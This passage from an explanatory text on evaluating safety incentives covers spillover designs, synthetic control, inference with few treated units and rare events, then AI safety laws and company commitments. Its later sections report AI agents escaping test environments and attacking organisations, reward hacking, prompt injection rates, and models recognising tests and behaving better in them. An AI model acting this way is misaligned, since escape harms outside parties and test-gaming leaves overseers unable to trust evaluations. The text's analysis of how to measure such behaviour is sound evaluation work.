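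An evaluator who compared Californian plants with their sister plants in other states would have overstated the programme's benefit, because the programme had made the sister plants dirtier. In OSHA's case, the sister plants became safer, so using them as the comparison group would have understated the benefit. Adding up the results for the whole firm avoids both errors.

### Designs that measure spillovers

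An evaluator can keep spillovers inside the treated group by assigning whole clusters, such as towns, to treatment or control. If firms influence only others in the same town, comparing treated towns with untreated ones gives the total effect, including spillovers. It cannot separate the direct effect from the spillovers, because every firm in a treated town comes under the incentive. Treating half the firms in every town would not separate them either, because there would be no untreated towns for comparison.

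Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, analyse a design that can tell the two apart. A lottery first decides what share of the firms in each town will come under the incentive, including a share of zero for some towns. A lottery within each town then picks the firms. Let Y(1, p) be the average outcome of treated firms in towns where the share is p, and Y(0, p) the average outcome of untreated firms there. Then

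- gap between treated and untreated firms = Y(1, p) − Y(0, p)
- spillover on untreated firms = Y(0, p) − Y(0, 0)
- total effect = p × Y(1, p) + (1 − p) × Y(0, p) − Y(0, 0).

Some invented figures show what the design can reveal:

| Share of firms treated | 0% | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries per 100 workers, untreated firms | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| Injuries per 100 workers, treated firms | – | 7.0 | 6.8 |
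| Gap between treated and untreated firms | – | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Spillover on untreated firms | – | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Total effect on the town's average | – | −0.4 | −1.05 |

As the programme expands from 25% to 75% of firms, the total benefit more than doubles because untreated firms improve too. The gap between treated and untreated firms shrinks, which could be mistaken for a loss of effectiveness. Displacement would instead produce a large gap with no overall benefit. If treated firms in the 25% towns had 7.1 injuries and untreated firms had 8.3, the gap would be −1.2, but the town's average would still be 8.0.

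Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) used this design in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* to study help for young, educated job seekers in France. In each of 235 local labour markets, they offered help to a randomly assigned share of eligible job seekers (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). After eight months, those offered help were more likely to have a stable job. But they found that the gains did not last and came partly at the expense of job seekers not offered help, so the programme had very little net benefit. A safety certificate that wins contracts could have the same flaw if certified firms simply took work from equally safe rivals.

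Baird and colleagues show that the more the share of firms under the incentive varies between clusters, the less precisely a trial of a given size estimates the incentive's average effect. The evaluator must also know the true share. In one trial they mention, researchers sampled every fourth household in a neighbourhood and offered treatment to 80% of those, so the true share was only 20%. The method also assumes that spillovers depend on how many firms in a cluster come under the incentive rather than on which ones, and that there are no spillovers between clusters. The last assumption fails if, for example, an AI developer changes a model to comply with one state's law and then sells the same model worldwide.

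Evaluators can also compare untreated firms at different distances from treated ones. The comparison needs some element of chance, such as OSHA's lottery or the cut-off for press releases, because firms near many inspected workplaces tend to be in industrial areas with more hazards. The more distant firms must also be far enough away to be unaffected. Johnson found that press releases still had an effect when he included workplaces up to 50 kilometres away, so an evaluator who used firms 20 kilometres away as an unaffected comparison group would probably have underestimated the effect.

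The right measure of distance depends on how the effect spreads, since news spreads through local papers but safety rules spread within a company. To measure the effect of the general threat of inspection, OSHA could announce more frequent inspections in some of its area offices, chosen by lottery. It had 81 area offices at the time of the lottery study, enough for a rough comparison. But a company with plants in several areas might respond to the announcement at all of them. The trial would then underestimate the effect unless the researchers analysed those companies separately.

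## Few firms and rare accidents

A trial across OSHA's 81 area offices would have dozens of offices in each group. But many safety incentives reach only one state or a handful of companies, and the accidents they target may happen only a few times a year. Both make it hard to tell whether a change in accidents came from the incentive or from chance.

### One state is one observation

Suppose one state starts to pay firms for safe conduct, and an evaluator has the injury rates of 10,000 workplaces there. The rates have a standard deviation of 5 injuries per 100 workers. If she treats the workplaces as unrelated, the standard error of the state's average is 5 / √10,000 = 0.05, and a fall of 0.2 relative to other states looks like overwhelming evidence. But the workplaces share the state's economy, weather and courts. If these shared influences typically move the state's average by 0.3 from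 one year to the next, the true standard error is

√(0.3² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.30,

and a fall of 0.2 is quite ordinary. Data on more workplaces would shrink only the 0.05.

The usual remedy is to treat each state as a cluster and calculate the standard error from the differences between states. This breaks down when only one state has the incentive. The calculation judges how much treated states vary by how far each one lies from the treated average. A single state is its own average, so the calculation puts its variation at zero. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated an incentive that does nothing, with 100 untreated units for comparison. A test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time did much worse:

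| Treated units | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 84% | 35% | 22% | 16% | 15% |

Whether there are enough treated firms depends on their number, not their share of the total, so 50 among 10,000 are usually enough. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) adds that having very few untreated clusters is just as bad as having very few treated ones. This matters when a rule covers nearly every large firm in an industry.

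When only one state is treated, the evaluator has to use either the untreated states or the treated state's own past to estimate how much its outcomes normally vary. Using the untreated states assumes that the treated state varies no more than they do, which is probably false for a small state among large ones. Using the treated state's past assumes that its variation hasn't changed.

### Building a synthetic California

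Synthetic control uses the untreated states to build a comparison and to judge how wrong that comparison might be. The best-known example is *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010), which estimated the effect of California's Proposition 99 on cigarette sales. Voters passed the measure in November 1988. It raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking education and advertising. California's sales had been diverging from the rest of the country's since the late 1970s, so difference-in-differences with the other states would have violated the parallel trends assumption.

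The researchers first narrowed the candidate states to 38 by dropping four that had started similar programmes, seven that had raised cigarette taxes by at least 50 cents, and the District of Columbia.

They then looked for the mix of candidates that best resembled California before 1989. If X_hj is characteristic h of state j, the method chooses weights w_j to minimise

Σ_h v_h × (X_h,California − Σ_j w_j X_hj)²,

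where v_h is the importance of characteristic h. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so the result is always an average of real states. The characteristics were cigarette sales in three earlier years, the price of cigarettes, income, beer consumption and the share of young people. The researchers set the v_h so that the mix followed California's sales from 1970 to 1988 as closely as possible. Synthetic California turned out to be 33.4% Utah, 23.4% Nevada, 19.9% Montana, 16.4% Colorado and 6.9% Connecticut.

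| Packs sold per person | 1975 | 1980 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 127.1 | 120.2 | 90.1 |
| Synthetic California | 127.0 | 120.4 | 91.6 |
| Average of the 38 states | 132.8 | 136.6 | 114.2 |

The two lines matched closely for 19 years. They would probably have separated at some point if smokers in the five states had responded differently from Californians to new prices or health warnings. Unlike difference-in-differences, synthetic control can therefore handle an unrecorded difference whose effect changes over time.

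The estimated effect in each year after 1988 is the gap between California's sales and the weighted average of the five states. By 2000, California's annual sales were about 26 packs per person below that average. From 1989 to 2000, the gap averaged almost 20 packs, or about 25%.

To see whether chance could produce such a gap, the researchers repeated the procedure for each of the 38 candidates, as if that state had passed the law. Any gap in these placebo runs is an error of the method. Because some states are hard to match even before 1989, the researchers divided each state's average squared gap after 1988 by its average squared gap before. California's ratio was about 130, the highest of the 39 states. If the law had no effect and every state was equally likely to have the highest ratio, the probability that California would have it is 1/39, or 0.026.

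Proposition 99 also prompted many towns to ban smoking in restaurants and workplaces, so the 25% is the effect of the whole package, not just the tax. The outcome measure is taxed sales, which would also fall if Californians bought smuggled cigarettes or drove to Nevada for them. Purchases in Nevada would also raise sales in synthetic California, widening the gap further. Abadie and colleagues cite evidence that few Californians lived close enough to a cheaper state for this to matter much.

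### When synthetic control fails

The method cannot work if no mix of candidates resembles the treated unit. New Hampshire sold more cigarettes per person than any other candidate state in every year before 1989, so no weighted average of the others could match it. The average squared gap between its sales and those of its closest mix was 3,437 in those years, compared with about 3 for California. A regulator that singles out the most dangerous firm in an industry creates the same problem. The evaluator can instead match firms on their changes from their own past averages, but this requires an assumption close to parallel trends.

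The estimate is also wrong if the incentive affects the candidates for comparison. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, suggests dropping candidates that may have been affected, although these are often the neighbours most similar to the treated unit. If they stay in, readers can at least see from the published weights which neighbours matter and whether the estimate is probably too high or too low.

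Random noise causes a less visible failure. With many candidates and only a few years of data, some mix of them will match the treated unit's past by luck and then drift away from it. An evaluator can check for this by pretending that the change came earlier. Abadie describes a study of how German reunification in 1990 affected West Germany's income per person. When the researchers moved the date back to 1980, synthetic West Germany still followed the real one until about 1990, and a gap opened only after that. An evaluator can also publish the weights before a law takes effect, much as researchers pre-register a trial.

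### Counting the possible draws

The placebo runs are a form of permutation test, which finds a p-value by counting. Suppose a lottery gives one of eight firms a safety bonus, and that firm then has the fewest accidents. If the bonus has no effect, each firm would have had the same number of accidents whichever firm the lottery picked, so the chance that it picked the safest one is 1/8, or 12.5%. This is the smallest p-value the trial can give, however large the effect. To reach significance at the 5% level, it would need at least 20 firms.

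Treating more of the eight firms helps a great deal. A lottery can pick four firms out of eight in

8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

ways, so the chance that it picks exactly the four safest is 1/70, or 1.4%. This is one-sided, meaning that it counts only results in favour of the bonus. Counting equally extreme results in both directions doubles it to 2.9%.

| Firms treated out of eight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
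| Possible draws | 8 | 28 | 56 | 70 |
| Smallest one-sided p-value | 12.5% | 3.6% | 1.8% | 1.4% |

The result still has to be almost perfect for the p-value to fall below 5%. Say the four treated firms have 2, 3, 4 and 6 accidents and the others have 5, 7, 8 and 9. The treated total is 15, and only one other draw of the 70 possible would give a total that low (2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 14), so the p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%. If the treated firms had 2, 3, 4 and 7 instead, and the others 5, 6, 8 and 9, four draws would give a total of 16 or less, and the p-value would be 5.7%.

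These probabilities are exact only if the firms were chosen at random. California was not, so its 0.026 measures how unusual its gap was among the 39 states, not the probability that the law worked. The number of candidates also limits how small the p-value can be. Bonander, Humphreys and Degli Esposti (2021), in *Synthetic Control Methods for the Evaluation of Single-Unit Interventions in Epidemiology*, studied a Florida law that extended the right to kill in self-defence. Using 15 candidate states for comparison, they estimated that homicides rose by 22%. Florida had the most extreme ratio of all 16 states, but the p-value was still 1/16, or 0.0625, the lowest possible value with 16 states. The same limit applies to laws that cover only a few AI developers.

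### Drink-driving in León

A road-safety study from Mexico shows several of these difficulties. From the end of 2018, the city of León increased its penalties for drunk driving, including at least 24 hours in jail, and set up more checkpoints. Quistberg, Perez-Ferrer and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of an enhanced sobriety checkpoints programme and publicity campaign*, built a synthetic León from 12 similar municipalities. They excluded municipalities in León's state in case the programme had affected them.

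| León compared with synthetic León, 2019 | Difference |
|---|---|
| Police reports, all collisions | −17% |
| Police reports, collisions with injuries | −33% |
| Police reports, fatal collisions | −28% |
| Death records, road deaths | −12% |
| Insurance claims, all collisions | +3% |
| Insurance claims, collisions with injuries | +4% |

The police reports suggest a large benefit, but the insurance claims suggest none. Quistberg and colleagues point out that the police tend to record more serious collisions, and that only about a third of Mexican vehicles are insured, perhaps those of safer drivers. But officers who spend their nights at checkpoints may have less time to write up collisions, which would lower the police figures without making anyone safer. The data cannot separate these explanations.

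The study reports that the falls in all collisions and in injury collisions are significant at the 5% level. Ranking León among 13 municipalities could not show this, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/13, or 7.7%. The study also contradicts itself about its placebo runs, describing them both as showing no clear difference and as agreeing with the significant result. Any benefit seems to have faded quickly. In a separate analysis of León's monthly figures, injury collisions fell by 44% at first, then rose by about 9% a month and passed their old level within the year.

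Neither the 28% fall in fatal collisions nor the 12% fall in road deaths was statistically significant. A real reduction of either size would save many lives, but one city has too few road deaths in a year to show whether these falls were real.

### Too few accidents to judge

Suppose an industry expects four serious incidents a year, and they happen independently of each other. The number in any one year then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of k incidents when λ are expected is

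P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!.

With λ = 4, the chance of a year without incidents is e^(−4), or 1.8%, and the chance of at most one is 9.2%, so only a year with none would be statistically significant at the 5% level. If a new incentive halves the rate, λ falls to 2 and the chance of a year without incidents rises to e^(−2), or 13.5%. That 13.5% is the study's statistical power, the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size, so the halving would go undetected in more than six years out of seven.

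A null result here is weak evidence against the incentive. The evaluator would get one 86.5% of the time if the incentive halved the accident rate, and 98.2% of the time if it had no effect. Someone who thought the two equally likely, and learned only that the result was not significant, should lower her probability that the incentive works from 50% to 47%.

A significant result is also misleading because it overstates the effect. The result is significant only if there are no incidents that year, which looks like a 100% reduction when the true reduction is 50%.

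Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the evaluator knows the expected number is four. She may know only that four incidents happened last year and none this year. If the rate did not change, each incident was equally likely to fall in either year, so the chance that all four fell last year is (1/2)⁴, or 6.3%. A year without incidents is then not significant either. Quiet years are also more common than the Poisson formula suggests if one careless contractor tends to cause several incidents in a row.

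### Learning more from few cases

Evaluators can count precursors, which are more frequent events that sometimes lead to serious accidents. One example is a near miss, such as a crane dropping a load just beside a worker. If an industry's near misses fall from 100 a year to 50, the drop is almost certainly not due to chance. Abadie also recommends such leading indicators when an effect takes years to appear.

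Fewer precursors may not mean fewer disasters, just as less red-light running may not mean fewer accidents. Counts of near misses also depend on workers' willingness to report them. The evaluator needs evidence that earlier measures that reduced the precursor also reduced serious incidents, not just that dangerous firms have more of both.

Repeating the measurement over several years adds incidents:

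| Years observed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents expected if the incentive does nothing | 4 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Highest count that is significant | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Chance of such a count if the rate halves | 13.5% | 43% | 61% | 79% |

Splitting one year into 12 months does not add statistical power, because the year still contains the same incidents. Five years of data give reasonable power, but by then new machines or other rules may have changed the rate, so four incidents a year may no longer be the right counterfactual. Repeated readings from one firm are also correlated, as are readings from workers in the same factory. If any two monthly safety scores have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 12 of them reduces the variance by less than half.

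Pooling several studies gives researchers more incidents to analyse without waiting more years. If five states each expect four incidents a year, pooling them gives 20 expected incidents in one year, with the same 79% power if the incentive halves the rate in every state. But the states may run different schemes under the same name, so the pooled figure may average schemes that work with schemes that do not. Unpublished studies are a more serious problem. If journals accepted only significant one-year results, every published study would report a year without incidents, and pooling them would suggest that the incentive eliminates accidents. Researchers can prevent this by agreeing on the outcome measure in advance and publishing every result.

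Finally, an evaluator can combine the data with what she believed beforehand, using Bayes' rule. Alvarez and colleagues note that some recent papers take this approach when few units are treated. In the simplest version, the incentive either halves the rate of four incidents a year or does nothing. Each possible count then changes the probability that it works:

| Incidents in the year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
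|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that it works, starting from 50% | 88% | 79% | 65% | 48% | 32% |
| Probability that it works, starting from 10% | 45% | 29% | 17% | 9% | 5% |

This makes better use of the data than a significance test, which treats both one incident and four incidents as "not significant". But with so few incidents, the starting belief matters as much as the evidence. After a year with one incident, an optimist would probably keep the programme and a sceptic might well cancel it. Stating the starting belief lets readers substitute their own and check whether the conclusion still holds, although it does not make the belief right.

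## Laws and public commitments for AI developers

A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, they have made public promises about safety, and laws in the European Union and several American states now cover the companies. Researchers have measured what the companies publish and how well it matches their promises, but have not yet shown how much of what they publish was caused by the promises or the laws.

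### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments include having people attack the models to find dangers (red-teaming), reporting publicly on what the models can and cannot do, and protecting the models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

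In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the signatories kept their promises. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

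| Company | Share of the 30 indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies' published average score is 52%. They did worst on protecting weights, where they averaged 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none got full marks. A low score does not prove that a company's weights are easy to steal, because a detailed description of its defences could help a thief, and some signatories hardly develop models. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies make no models that produce either and often got these points automatically.

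The scores depend on what companies disclose as well as what they do. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that started an insider-threat programme after signing but did not disclose it would get no point, while a company could get the point by publishing a description of a programme it had before signing.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged about 43% (the paper's text gives 44.6%, but its scores for the eight companies average 42.9%). Two extra months can hardly explain the gap, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. The individual scores support this. Six of the seven early signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, and they average 74%. The seventh,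 Inflection, got 37%, the same as the lowest scorers in the September group. Inflection is only one company, but no other early signatory can help separate the effect of signing early from that of being a leading developer.

### Compliance and effect

A compliance score shows how much of a promise a company has kept, not how much the promise changed what it did. Two invented companies show how far apart the two can be:

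| | Indicators met | Indicators it would have met without signing | Compliance score | Effect of signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 24 | 22 | 80% | +2 |
| Company B | 12 | 4 | 40% | +8 |

Company A's score is twice company B's, but the commitments changed four times as much at company B. The White House study has no figures for the third column because it scored no company before July 2023 and none that never signed. For example, every signatory met the indicator for reporting what its models can do, but Wang and colleagues point out that companies have commercial reasons to do this anyway.

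An evaluator could fill part of the gap by applying the same 30 indicators to what the companies had published by June 2023, and to companies that never signed. She would need to use web archives, because companies often remove old documents, and to hide the dates and company names from the scorers as far as possible. Selection would remain a problem, as it was with the chemical firms that joined Responsible Care.

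Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report, perhaps after six months, what they did to meet each one, so that outsiders can judge whether the commitments changed anything. These reports would improve the record, but they would not by themselves show what a company would have done without the commitment, because companies have an interest in crediting their pledges with things they had already planned.

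### The AI Act on Hugging Face

The EU's AI Act sets penalties for breaking its rules. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, for signs of a response to the Act. Most models, datasets and demonstration apps there have a card, a page where the owner describes them.

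The researchers searched about 4.2 million cards and found 1,394 that referred to the Act, or roughly one in 3,000. Of the 1,012 model cards among them, 955 contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, often only a sentence or two. Owners typically wrote that they complied or that users had to, without explaining how. The researchers also found 41 discussions and 132 descriptions of file changes that mentioned the Act. Fifteen discussions alleged a violation, but one user started ten of them.

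The count cannot show that the law has had almost no effect. A developer can comply by publishing a training-data summary that doesn't name the Act, and the search would miss it. Many of the repositories are not general-purpose models, and open-source models are partially exempt unless they pose systemic risk as defined in the Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also describe the cards only as they stood in September 2026, so there is no earlier level to compare them with.

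However, Hugging Face keeps old versions of its files, which would allow a much stronger study. An evaluator could reconstruct the model cards month by month and record how many contain a training-data summary, then compare general-purpose models with models that the duty does not cover, such as programs that only sort photographs, before and after August 2025. This difference-in-differences study would include thousands of models, but it would mostly describe the paperwork of small developers and reveal little about how the largest ones handle danger.

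### Indexes that score the same companies again

A repeated index at least provides a before and an after. The most recent is by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. A panel of experts grades companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, on the American scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Seven companies appear both in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026:

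| | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |

California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, took effect between these two editions. An evaluator could treat the five American companies as covered by the law and the two Chinese companies as a comparison group. The American scores rose by an average of 0.03 and the Chinese scores by 0.18, so the law would appear to have lowered safety scores by 0.15 points. Without xAI, the American scores also rose by an average of 0.18, and the apparent effect disappears. Part of the fall in xAI's score may not reflect its conduct, because the index gives credit for returning the institute's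 questionnaire and xAI did not return it.

The index has other weaknesses as an outcome measure. The experts may weight the indicators in each area as they see fit, and both the panel and the list of indicators have changed. The Future of Life Institute also has to assume that official company reports are truthful. An overall grade can hide changes in opposite directions. Anthropic's score hardly changed, although the 2026 edition criticises it and three other leading developers for weakening or dropping promises to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. The same edition notes that five American companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds and independent audits. This pattern would be expected if the laws had changed documents more than decisions, though the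 timing alone does not prove it.

A change of method can alter a trend, as Stanford's transparency index shows. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The rise in 2024 came largely from a new procedure that let companies submit information they had never published. For 2025, the team added indicators and raised the standard for several others (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025), so the 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable either.

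Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues could measure how much of the decline is real by scoring the 2024 documents against the 2025 indicators. They also found that signatories of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than other companies, but again, the more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

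### What the laws offer an evaluator

Several laws now apply, or will soon apply, to frontier developers from different dates. In early December 2026, they stood as follows:

| Law | Start | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | In force |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | In force |
| EU AI Act, power to fine developers of these models | 2 August 2026 | Information requests sent, no formal proceedings yet |
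| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Enacted, not yet in effect |
| Illinois, outside audits | 2028 | Enacted, not yet in effect |

The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, and can restrict access to a model, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about particular incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans formal proceedings against both, though possibly not until January.

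The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Because the laws overlap, New York's may change little at companies that already comply with California's. An evaluator who found no effect from the New York law in January 2027 therefore could not conclude that such laws do nothing. The Illinois law is a better test because its audlit requirement is new.

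Even there, the comparison may become less clear before 2028. In September 2026, California passed laws to register and accredit AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the laws do not require developers to be audited, but that an audit can reduce a developer's legal liability. Some developers may therefore already have auditors when the Illinois rule begins.

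Laws can also change in practice after they take effect. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that the choices California makes while implementing SB 53 will affect how AI is governed elsewhere. Those choices also determine the treatment an evaluator is studying. If the state starts to check safety frameworks closely in 2027, being covered by SB 53 will be a different treatment from what it was in 2026.

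A narrower EU rule, which took effect on 2 December 2026, may be easier to study. It bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). Sellers can withdraw such apps from Europe and keep selling them elsewhere, so a researcher could compare weekly counts of them in European and other app stores before and after the ban. The Commission questioned Google and Apple about these apps the day the ban began, so the companies may remove them worldwide, which would hide part of the effect. Users might also move to websites, which would make the ban look more effective than it is.

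### Thresholds with almost nobody near them

A regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a threshold, can't measure the effect of SB 53's heaviest duties. These apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The research organisation Brookings counts between five and eight such companies, which is too few for an evaluator to estimate a line on either side of the threshold. Google and Meta also earn hundreds of times the revenue threshold, so an evaluator can't infer what they would have done without the law from a small company just below it.

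The AI Act has a lower threshold. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations automatically counts as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The AI Office can also designate other models. Only a few models are in this category.

Many more models lie near 10²³ calculations, the level a Commission guideline uses to judge whether a model is general-purpose. An evaluator could compare how well developers document models just above and just below it. But this figure is not legally binding, developers often do not publish how much computing power they used, and those who do may have deliberately stayed below it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found one model card whose owner cited 10²³ as a reason the Act did not apply.

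### One model sold everywhere

Comparing states with and without a law usually can't measure the law's effect on model safety, because a developer usually sells the same model in both. If California's SB 53 makes a model safer, users in Texas benefit as much as users in California. In the notation used earlier for spillovers, τ_T = τ_C, so the measured difference between the states is zero however large the effect is.

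Researchers could compare companies instead of places, but the laws cover nearly every developer of similar size. A synthetic control for OpenAI would therefore have to combine much smaller companies, and no weighted average of them is likely to match OpenAI's past behaviour. Including foreign developers only partly solves this, because the AI Act also covers those that sell to Europeans.

Developers also knew about SB 53's disclosure duties before they took effect. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced them on 9 July 2025, almost six months earlier. A study that used December 2025 as its baseline could therefore miss most of the response. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California published recommendations for stricter legislation on 18 November 2026, including safety standards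 and continuing oversight. A developer that tightens its procedures in 2027 may be complying with SB 53 or preparing for a stricter law.

The AI Act duties that the EU can enforce with fines from August 2026 have applied since August 2025. A change in developers' behaviour in August 2026 would therefore show at most what the threat of fines added, not the effect of the Act as a whole.

### The incidents of July 2026

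The date the European Commission gained its power to fine is also a poor one for a before-and-after comparison, because OpenAI and Anthropic had strong reasons unrelated to the EU to tighten their controls that summer. In July 2026, just before that date, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic revealed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

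Suppose a developer's agents break out of their test environment six times between February and July, and twice between August and January. In a before-and-after study, the EU would get credit for preventing four incidents. But the developer may have been reacting to embarrassment, angry customers or investigations in the United States. Companies were also changing their practices for other reasons. *AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI announced it would allow some form of embedded outside evaluators, and that Anthropic took further steps on its own.

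Comparing developers that the EU has questioned closely with the others would not show whether the questioning changed their behaviour. The Commission singled out OpenAI and Anthropic because of these incidents, so regression to the mean would make its questions look effective even if they had no effect.

It is not clear whether the EU's AI Act covers models that are still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market, while a Commission official thinks it also applies once a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market. Until this is settled, an evaluator will not know whether developers who control models in testing more strictly are responding to a legal duty.

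Counting reported incidents has the same weakness as counting reported injuries. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, so better compliance could raise the number reported while the number that actually occur falls. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the responsible EU commissioner, as saying that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

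### Testing the models directly

An outsider can test a model without relying on the developer's reports. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that does this with 17 sets of tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of the results. Rates of reward hacking, in which a model uses a loophole to earn a good score without doing the task, ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tracker also measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against one of Nvidia's open models.

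Differences this large leave plenty of room for improvement that an evaluator could detect. But a single round of results, like a single compliance score, can't establish cause. Google's models are among the best on one measure and among the worst on the other, and the same laws apply to both. Researchers could get a baseline by running today's tests on older models that are still available.

A more awkward problem is that some models can tell when they are in a test. OpenAI has said that its newer models increasingly do so and adapt their answers, according to a report by The Decoder listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*. If b is the rate of unsafe behaviour in ordinary use, q is the share of tests that the model recognises, and the model always behaves well in those, then

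measured rate = b × (1 − q).

Suppose a model behaves unsafely in 10% of ordinary cases but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises 20% of tests, the measured rate of unsafe behaviour is 8%. If its successor behaves no better in ordinary cases but recognises 60% of tests, the measured rate halves to 4%.

A law could cause this error by leading developers to test more and train their models on the results, which may teach the models what a test looks like. Comparison with developers not covered by the law would not remove the error, because those developers might train on fewer such tests. Excluding the tests that a model visibly recognises helps only partly, since it may recognise others without showing it. Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real tasks. They can also check a random sample of the model's behaviour in ordinary use, but this requires the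 developer's cooperation and protection for users' privacy.

### When a weak rule might backfire

A hospital that wants a chatbot will usually buy an existing model and adapt it, so lawmakers have to decide whether to regulate the developer, the organisation that adapts the model, or both. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a weak rule for the adapting organisation alone can make the final product less safe. Direct tests could also help to check this prediction from economic theory.

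A simplified version shows why. The developer first brings the model to a safety level β₀, at a cost of β₀². The adapting company then raises it to β₁, at a cost of (β₁ − β₀)². Customers pay 4β₁ for the product, and the two companies share this equally. Their profits are

developer: 2β₁ − β₀²
adapting company: 2β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)².

Without a rule, each company adds safety until adding more would cost more than it earns. Each stops at 1, so the product reaches a safety level of 2 and each company earns 2 × 2 − 1 = 3.

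Now a regulator requires the adapting company to reach a safety level of at least 1.6. If the developer spends nothing on safety, the adapting company must provide all of it. It still makes a profit of 3.2 − 2.56 = 0.64, so it complies. The developer gets its half of the revenue, 3.2, at no cost. That is more than the 3 it earned before, so it stops investing, and safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

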